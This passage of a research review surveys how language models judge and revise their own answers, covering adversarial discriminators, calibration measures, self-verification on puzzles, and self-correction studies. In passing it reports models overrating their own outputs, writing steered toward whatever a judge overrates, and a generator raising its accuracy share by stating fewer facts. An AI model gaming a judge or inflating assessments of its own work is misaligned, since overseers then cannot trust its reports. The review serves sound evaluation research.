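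Half of the discriminator's training pairs came from a store of earlier answers. Without them, the score fell to 35.4%, because the generator cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the discriminator no longer detected. By contrast, stored images had harmed the GANs that Pfau and Vinyals trained. This may be because a GAN's discriminator has to estimate how common an image is in current output, while a discriminator that compares pairs can learn which answer is better regardless of who wrote it.

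With a 7-billion-weight model, RARO reached 57.5% on DeepMath. The best other method without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker reached 66.2%. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for plain imitation, but the rewards oscillated during training. RARO doesn't need a program to check answers, but it does need expert answers, which on mathematics problems come close to being an answer key.

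RARO's discriminator also remained useful for selection after training. Cai and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each problem and then judge them in a knockout tournament, with no expert answer present. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the 1.5-billion-weight model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for a 3-billion-weight one. A model trained with an answer checker improved at a similar rate with the same procedure, so the gains may not be due entirely to adversarial training.

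### Checking the discriminator's claims

An output can resemble an expert's and still be wrong, so some methods also give the discriminator information about correctness. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) split each chain of reasoning into short slices and had a discriminator mark each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoning model receives a point for a correct final answer, plus the share of its slices marked sound. The discriminator receives rewards for telling generated slices from reference ones and for verdicts that match the correctness of the final answer.

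With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. These figures compare each model with its own score before the training, so some of the gain may come from the answer key rather than the discriminator. The method also relies on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and labels from OpenAI's o4-mini to train the discriminator.

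In *RLAC* (2025), the discriminator, called a critic, reads an output and names one likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An outside validator then checks that claim. The critic earns the reward if the flaw is real, and the generator earns it if not. The reward therefore depends on the validator's result, and the critic only chooses what the validator checks.

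This approach raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B from 65% to 89%. The validator compared claims with Wikipedia and made about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact needed about 439,000 checks to reach 87%.

The experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model separate the validator's contribution from the critic's. When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, 60.7% of the trained model's facts were correct, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. With a working validator but a frozen critic, the share rose to 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%. But the generator achieved this partly by generating fewer facts. It produced 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 under the full method and 19.6 before training.

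## How accurately do language models judge their own answers?

The discriminators described so far learned from experts' answers, a teacher's answers or a validator's checks. A language model can also judge an answer using only the question, the answer and its own weights. How much to trust its judgment depends on the task, the model and how the program prompts it.

### Ways to ask for a verdict

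Suppose a model has answered that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. A program can show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. If "true" gets 0.72 and "false" gets 0.08, the model's confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. This requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

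The program can also have the model write a score, such as "90%" or "17 out of 20", or a critique that ends with a verdict. A critique takes much more text, but the model can draw on the checking steps it has written when it gives its verdict. A pairwise comparison, like those RARO's discriminator makes, ranks two answers without showing whether either is right. Models can also favour an answer because it comes first or second, so well-designed programs vary the order.

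Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, without having the model judge any of them. If 14 of 20 answers are "1932", the confidence in that answer is 70%. A mistake that the model makes every time therefore gets a confidence of 100%. The method also doesn't work for essays, which never match.

A written score discards information, because it reports only the number the model settled on. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead average over all the scores the model might have written:

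R = Σ p(v) φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of writing score v and φ(v) is its numerical value. For example, if a model puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on 4 for one answer, and 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 for another, its most likely score is 5 for both. The averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model compared records of AI agents' work on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Written scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while averaged scores never tied. The model judged one pair 100 times on a five-point scale. The written score was higher for the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged score was higher for the successful attempt 69 times and for the failed attempt 31 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices in total, so the average recovered some information. A 20-level scale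 raised the averaged score's correct choices from 69 to 77.

Repeating the evaluation 16 times and averaging the results raised accuracy over many pairs from 74.7% to 77.5%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, weighted by group size. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers of which 70 are right, and 60% to another 100 of which 60 are right, its ECE is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

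Confidence scores are useful for selecting answers only if they separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. A model can be calibrated without it. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

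Discrimination and calibration do not always go together. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* had eleven models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, choose between two of their own solutions and state their confidence. The models that discriminated most confidently tended to be the worst calibrated. An ensemble of larger models supplied the answers treated as correct, so some of them may be wrong. Picking the best of several answers requires only discrimination, but deciding whether to act on a single answer also requires calibration.

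A model can't measure its own calibration error. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that any estimate made without true labels can be off by as much as 0.5 in the worst case, whatever other signals the model provides. For example, a model that reports 100% confidence every time has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are right and 1 if all are wrong. Its outputs look the same in both cases, so even the safest estimate, 0.5, is off by 0.5. Confidence can still help to rank answers. In the paper's experiments, its rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.95.

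An evaluator makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong answer and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. If the evaluator gives scores, a stricter cutoff reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Which error is worse depends on the use. A program that can easily try again can tolerate many false rejections, as long as it eventually accepts an answer.

### Early evidence of calibrated confidence

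*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, shaped much of this research. On multiple-choice and true/false questions, the larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy well when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). P(True) was encouragingly accurate on a wide range of tasks and improved with model size.

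The model judged an answer more accurately after seeing it alongside many of its other answers to the same question, probably because disagreement among the answers shows that the model was guessing.

The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any answer was proposed. The predicted probability rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint. This ability generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

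These results concern the model's internal probabilities, mostly on questions with short answers. They don't show whether a model can find the faulty step in a long solution, or whether a confidence percentage it writes out is as reliable as those probabilities.

### GPT-4 as its own verifier

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) uses puzzles whose answers a short program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscure names, such as "succumb" for an action.

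GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate query, judged it. If it rejected the solution, it received its own critique and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier, a program that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. They ran 100 puzzles of each kind and measured GPT-4's error rates separately on 500 to 4,100 proposed solutions.

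| Puzzle | False acceptance | False rejection | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as verifier | Solved with sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The last column shows results with a sound verifier that reported only whether the answer was right. When the verifier also identified the first error, the Blocksworld figure rose to 87%, but the other figures changed little.

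Accuracy alone would make GPT-4 look like a better judge than it was. It gave the right verdict on 79.6% of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans, but 397 of the plans were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4%, while rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4 based many of its rejections on invented facts. When it judged 100 correct colourings, it claimed a nonexistent link in 72 of them, usually between two points of the same colour.

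A fairly good verifier can still be of little use when right answers are rare. In the Game of 24, about 5 of 100 first attempts are right. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4 would accept 4 of those 5 and 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the solutions it approved would be wrong.

When the researchers had GPT-4 reason step by step before judging its answers in the Game of 24, its false acceptances fell to 0.2% and its false rejections to 4.3%. It solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, but produced 17 times as much output. On graph colouring, it still rejected 60% of correct solutions and solved none of the problems.

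With the sound verifier, GPT-4 did about as well without any critique. When the program simply asked the original question up to 25 times until the verifier accepted an answer, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 44% of the colourings, 72% of Blocksworld and 14% of Mystery Blocksworld. (Whether critiques help a model to revise its answers is a separate matter.)

All of these results come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Recent models often reason at length by default, so the step-by-step results are probably a better guide to how they would perform. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested newer models on proofs they were given. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. A model that rejects every proof scores 50%. The models ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B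 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. GPT-4's error rates on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld correspond to balanced accuracies of 49% and 51%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the newer models scored well above chance. Their performance was still sensitive to the prompt, and one choice of prompt lowered GPT-5.2's by 27.3%.

### Choosing among its own answers

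A language model can write a correct answer and then fail to pick it out from its other attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested GPT-5.4-mini on 86 AIME problems, which are easy to grade because their answers are whole numbers. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked one by its own judgment. At least one of the eight was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

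Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have achieved over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Using the models' verdicts therefore helped, but achieved less than half of the possible gain. Majority voting did no better on these problems.

Jain also tried outside verifiers. A stronger verifier from another model family scored 3.5 percentage points higher than self-selection, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. With 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-mini produced a right answer but didn't choose it on 11 problems, which is firmer evidence. Jain also claims that this gap between producing and choosing right answers widens as generation improves, and calls it a structural ceiling on self-improvement.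 Results from two smaller commercial models are not enough to establish a trend or a ceiling.

Results on code look similar. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each Terminal-Bench V2 task five times. It succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%, which is 38% of the gain a perfect choice would have given. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the same judge chose among three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for a perfect choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% on its own, only 1.4 points less than the judge's choices.

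Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older and generally weaker model than GPT-5.5, so a judge evidently doesn't have to be as capable as the generator to be useful. This is consistent with Jain's result, because Jain's weaker verifier did worse than the generator's own choices but not necessarily worse than a random choice, while Kwok and colleagues measured their gains against a single attempt. In these two tests, the judge and the generator were always different models. The judge could also see error messages and command results in the records of the agents' work, which gave it outside evidence that a mathematical solution alone doesn't contain.

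### Recognising facts

A model can't work out a fact such as a date in this way, since it either retains some trace of it or doesn't. To study how models develop the ability to check facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them on invented ones, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They used eight open models from four families and 25 facts in each of six subjects. The training data included only plain statements of the facts, with no questions about them.

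Every model learned to confirm facts before it could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts quickly collapsed, while their ability to check them declined slowly and levelled off higher. So there is a period, both when a model is learning a fact and when it is forgetting it, in which it can check the fact more accurately than it can produce it.

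When training changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training text stated the new answer without saying that the old one was false, which is how most real corrections appear. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 show traces of this problem. When asked about weekly song charts, they were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. The models most often fail to reject wrong answers that used to be right or nearly right.

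More reasoning left the models' overall accuracy at checking facts roughly unchanged, but made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements. An extra step can expose an error in mathematics, but reasoning is little help in checking a basketball score that the model only half remembers.

It can help to ask a model about each candidate answer separately. Suppose two people propose different scores for an old basketball game and one is right. GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If its two judgments are independent, it would accept only the right score about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both about 10% and neither about 18%. But the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject.

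Nobody can compute a false acceptance rate this way for poems and essays, because there is no agreed set of right and wrong outputs. Researchers can only measure how often a model's preferences agree with people's. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat taste separately from facts and computation. The main evidence they mention is that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, so they can apparently recognise some quality they can't produce.

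### Confidence while the answer is still in progress

A model that noticed its mistakes as it made them could go back before building on them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. After each step of a solution, the model gave its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was right, both as percentages. Theron kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in each solution. On a separate set of solutions with known errors, Claude located the exact step 85% of the time.

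The models' confidence hardly changed at the first mistake in a solution. In the 2,017 solutions with a mistake, each model's average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 and in under 2% for the other models.

Later steps are more likely to be wrong, so the step number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.7. To remove this effect, Theron compared only steps at the same position. The models' confidence then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, which is close to guessing.

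The percentages were also inconsistent with one another. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance. The models mostly gave the whole chain the same figure as the latest step. Qwen2.5's stated confidence in the whole solution was on average 9 percentage points higher than the product of its confidence in the steps.

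The models did respond to doubt that came from outside. Theron replaced both percentages at the first wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Phi-4 went on to reach the right answer in 24.5% of cases when given 10%, and in 2% when given 95%. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 20.8% and 10.6%. But when the partial solution was correct, introducing doubt lowered Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%.

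An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore helps overall only if more than c/(g + c) of its alarms are true, where g is the number of points gained by doubting a wrong step and c is the number lost by doubting a right one. For Llama, that threshold is 13/(10.2 + 13), or 56%. The models' own percentages were far too unreliable to serve as such an alarm.

These results are far worse than those of Kadavath and colleagues, and the difference in method may explain much of the gap. Theron didn't measure the models' probabilities, which can reveal doubt that a written percentage hides. Theron also didn't ask the models to judge the same steps afterwards in a fresh query, which might have worked better. None of the four was a reasoning model trained to review its work.

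### Why models approve their own mistakes

Gaps in a model's knowledge affect both its answers and its judgments of them. The problem is worst when the training text repeats a popular misconception, because the model can easily give the misconception as an answer and then judge it correct.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a contrast that fits this explanation. It compares asking a model to check its answer with using the total probability the model originally gave that answer, which needs no second query. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, checking raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.753 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, checking did worse than the answer's probability, which reached an AUROC of 0.742, and its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In such cases, checking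 seems to add little information that the answer didn't already contain.

Small models may also be less cautious when judging answers than when giving them. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano declined most questions on thinly covered facts but gave a verdict when they asked it to check a proposed answer.

In another experiment, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge several kinds of expression in the Game of 24. It gave the right verdict on 95.5% of random expressions and on 92.1% of correct ones with one operation changed, but on only 71% of those it had written itself. A verifier's accuracy on artificial errors can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on its own errors. GPT-4's attempts may have been harder to judge simply because they came closer to 24 than random expressions do.

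Models may also favour text because it is their own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 could tell their own summaries from other writers' more often than chance, and that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured it. One possible reason is that a model assigns a high probability to text in its own style and may treat that as a sign of quality.

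How often a model prefers its own answers doesn't prove that it is biased toward them, because they may be better. If its answers are better than a rival's on 70% of questions, an impartial judge would also choose them 70% of the time. A fair test has to compare answers of equal quality, or check whether the model overlooks errors in its own answers that it catches in others'. An answer key makes this possible for mathematics, but prose requires human ratings, which are noisy.

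A model's bias towards its own work can't explain Jain's result, because the model wrote all eight solutions it judged. It could still have favoured its most typical solution over a less familiar one that was right.

### Longer tasks

When an agent works for hours, judging the result means assessing hundreds of decisions, and a single bad one may spoil the rest. In one of Kwok and colleagues' examples, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful attempt ran the original query for five minutes and compared the outputs. The failed attempt built a new database instead and never compared the outputs on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this difference but described the successful attempt only as "slightly cleaner", so the two got nearly the same score.

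Kwok and colleagues also had Gemini score unfinished attempts after successive steps, as a measure of progress. The rank correlation between score and step number was 0.848 for attempts that succeeded and 0.769 for attempts that failed. They treat the difference as a warning signal, but it is a weak one because the scores of failing agents also rose fairly steadily.

Research is harder still to judge, because it has no test to pass at the end. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to the trade publication Research & Development World, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and reviewers criticised their weak experimental design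 and unsupported conclusions. The agents had plenty of time to find these faults themselves, but the reported scores come only from the human reviewers, so they don't show whether the agents missed the faults or recognised them and couldn't fix them.

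## Does an answer improve when the model critiques and revises it?

A model that revises its answers can introduce errors as well as correct them. In several of the best-known early experiments, however, the program allowed the model to revise only wrong answers.

### Generate, critique, revise

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that runs within one session and doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes an answer. A second prompt gives it the question and answer and asks for specific criticism, and a third asks for a revision that takes the criticism into account. The criticism and revision steps repeat up to four times, and the earlier versions and critiques stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticized the program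 as slow, suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, and used the formula in its revision.

The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a dialogue, the judge preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time. The judge was also GPT-4, although Madaan and colleagues report a 71% correlation between its preferences and those of humans on this task. On school mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critiques of its mathematics show why the loop did so little there, since it wrote in 94% of them that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points.

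Part of the improvement came from the critique itself. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% when it rewrote them without a critique, and 27.5% when it wrote a specific critique first.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop to tasks that an agent can attempt several times. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping no more than three notes. This raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Giving the model its previous attempt also helped, but in one test adding the notes raised accuracy by another 8 points.

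Most of Reflexion's feedback came from outside the model. On the Wikipedia questions, a program checked each answer against the answer key and returned whether it was right. In a set of simulated household tasks, the environment signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule detected attempts that had become repetitive or had passed 30 actions. The agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran its code on them. It solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, compared with the previous best of 80% by GPT-4. The test results are partly outside evidence because they come from running the code, but a model that has misunderstood the problem can write a test that checks for the wrong result.

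### How strong models lose from revision

Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first, b the share of those right answers that revision breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The accuracy after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong ones that become right. Revision helps only if f is greater than ab/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% accuracy and breaks 5% of its right answers therefore has to fix more than 45% of its wrong ones. If it started at 50%, it would have to fix more than 5%. A strong model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be hard to fix, because they tend to be on the hardest questions.

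*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured b and f for 29 open models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, and Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no questions about short passages both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The larger model broke only 5.4%, but its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2% because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

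### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier experiments with and without the answer key. In the original versions, the program checked each answer against the key and stopped revising as soon as the answer was right. Without the key, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

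| Model | Test | First answer | Revised without the key | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
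| GPT-4 | Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Stopping at the first right answer sets b to zero, so accuracy can't fall however poor the critiques are. Even blind guessing would then look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so two random guesses among the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, not far below the 89.7% it reached with critiques. (Stechly and colleagues likewise found that, with a sound verifier, GPT-4 did about as well by trying again as by revising from a critique.)

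Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost the most on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so a request to review the answer pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. After one round on GSM8K, the open model Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the prompt. None of the three prompts raised the accuracy of either model tested with them. Some of the losses are small in absolute terms. GPT-4's drop of 6.5 points on GSM8K, for example, amounts to 13 of 200 questions.

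Revising an answer also takes several calls to the model, which could instead generate more independent answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's solutions over two rounds, for nine responses in total, and got 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

A poor first prompt also produced some apparent gains. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues moved the more informative instructions from the critique stage into the first prompt. The first attempt then covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

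### The conditions for success

In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues applied two of these objections to the wider literature. They excluded results that depended on information a real user wouldn't have, such as Reflexion's comparison with the answer key, and results that started from a needlessly weak first answer. For example, some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained examples with the wrong labels. They found no major study among the rest in which a model reliably corrected itself on general tasks by being prompted for its own feedback.

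They did find that correction works in some circumstances. It is most dependable when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. Developers can also train a model to give feedback or make corrections, usually with a large set of examples. Prompting alone can be enough when checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list by asking separately where each person was born.

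In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues identify feedback as the bottleneck, since models can usually fix an error once it has been reliably pointed out. But it is easy to overestimate how well a model can check a simple task. Kamoi and colleagues class the Game of 24 as easy to verify, yet GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions when Stechly and colleagues had it judge them without reasoning first.

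### What newer models gain

Zhang's results are more mixed than those of Huang and colleagues. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 combinations on the yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Some gains were large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. The claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore too broad, but developers can't assume that a revision will help.

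The wording of the instruction still affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Compared with that request, instructions that pushed the models to switch made more additional right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, using the classifier eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain. Training such a classifier requires questions with known answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records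 don't establish for every model that the test questions were separate from the training questions.

Revision can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the model reaches its length limit before stating the answer or states it in an unexpected format. If the revised response gives the correct answer in a form the program can read, the program records a correction.

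In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer. They tested Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion weights, with long reasoning mode turned off, and the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, revision appeared to raise the 9-billion-weight Qwen model's score by 14.5 points. Of those points, 13.8 came from questions on which the program could not read the first answer, and only 0.7 came from questions on which it could read both answers.

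When the model revised an unreadable answer, it might have corrected a mistake as well as fixed the format. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both attempts and made the model finish each one with a single valid option letter. The gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Over the eight combinations of model and test in which unreadable answers were common, requiring a letter closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect on readable answers. Part of the remaining gain may be real correction, or the request for a letter may itself have prompted a slightly better answer.

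The same fault can make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off text, the 2-billion-weight Qwen model seemed to lose 5.3 points on MMLU when it revised its answers. With clearer prompts and more room to write, it seemed to gain 8.0 points. Among answers that the program could read both before and after revision, the effect was small with either set of prompts, and with the clearer ones it was a loss of 2.3 points.

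Formatting could also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's jump in Zhang's test. Its first score of 17.4% on GSM8K is suspiciously low, given that Meta reported about 84% when it released the model, and Zhang's program counted unreadable answers as wrong.

After Chen and colleagues removed the formatting effect, the models with 4 to 12 billion weights changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most tests. The two smallest models changed between 4.5% and 20%, usually for the worse. The 4-billion-weight model did gain 3 points on short factual questions. Two much larger models showed no net gain on readable answers, but this is weak evidence about large models in general because between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable.

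### Checking inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, and these experiments don't measure that checking. Zhang's set included several reasoning models, but the experiment tested whether another revision helped after they had finished thinking. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, revision corrected 27 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's wrong answers and made 31 of its right answers wrong. This result is hard to interpret because the program had cut off 650 of the first chains of thought at 1,024 tokens.

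In 2025, Kang and colleagues provided more direct evidence by examining the reasoning of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found that once a model had reached an answer, its further checking mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. Phrases such as "let me check" are therefore poor evidence that a correction took place. Stopping the models early cut the text by about a quarter and accuracy by about 3%, which suggests that the checking does occasionally correct a wrong answer.

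A count of changed answers also leaves out errors that a model catches before giving its first answer. If the model drops a minus sign and fixes it two lines later, the correction isn't counted, even though the error would have ruined the solution. Theron's experiment gives some reason to think that such corrections matter, because Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 reached the right answer more often when Theron inserted doubt at their first wrong step. It is still hard to say how often a reasoning model's own checks lead it to correct an error mid-solution, because comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones doesn't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of working through more steps.

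### Many rounds

Most of the benefit of the Self-Refine loop comes early. When models had to fit many concepts into one sentence, average coverage across three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round, then to 46.7% after the second and 49.7% after the third. On tasks with several criteria, a later version could improve on one and get worse on another. For example, an acronym might become easier to pronounce but lose its connection to the title. Madaan and colleagues therefore had the model score each version on several criteria and used the scores to choose one.

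A model's scores for its own outputs become less trustworthy over repeated rounds of revision. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared six language models' self-assigned scores with more reliable outside measures. The models scored their outputs too highly on tasks that included translation and mathematics, and this self-bias grew as they revised, although their text became more fluent and easier to understand. The bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate external feedback.

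In the same year, Pan and colleagues had one language model both write and judge essays. Over repeated rounds, the judge's ratings rose while human ratings did not. The gap depended on the model's size and on whether the writer and the judge saw the same conversation. Nobody had trained the model to raise its scores, but putting the judge's comments into the next prompt steered the writing towards whatever the judge overrated. If a judge overrates confident phrasing, each round of its advice will make the essay more confident and raise the essay's score, even if the argument is no better. Keeping the highest-scoring version makes the problem worse, for the same reason that choosing the highest of several critic estimates inflates the estimate.

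Some improvements in style are real, though. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently, and it pulled the text towards the revising model's usual way of writing. This fits the pattern in Self-Refine, since a model can make a sentence read better without identifying its errors. The survey also reports that almost all newer systems base their critiques on an outside signal, such as a search result or the output of a program.

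### Critiques that use a tool

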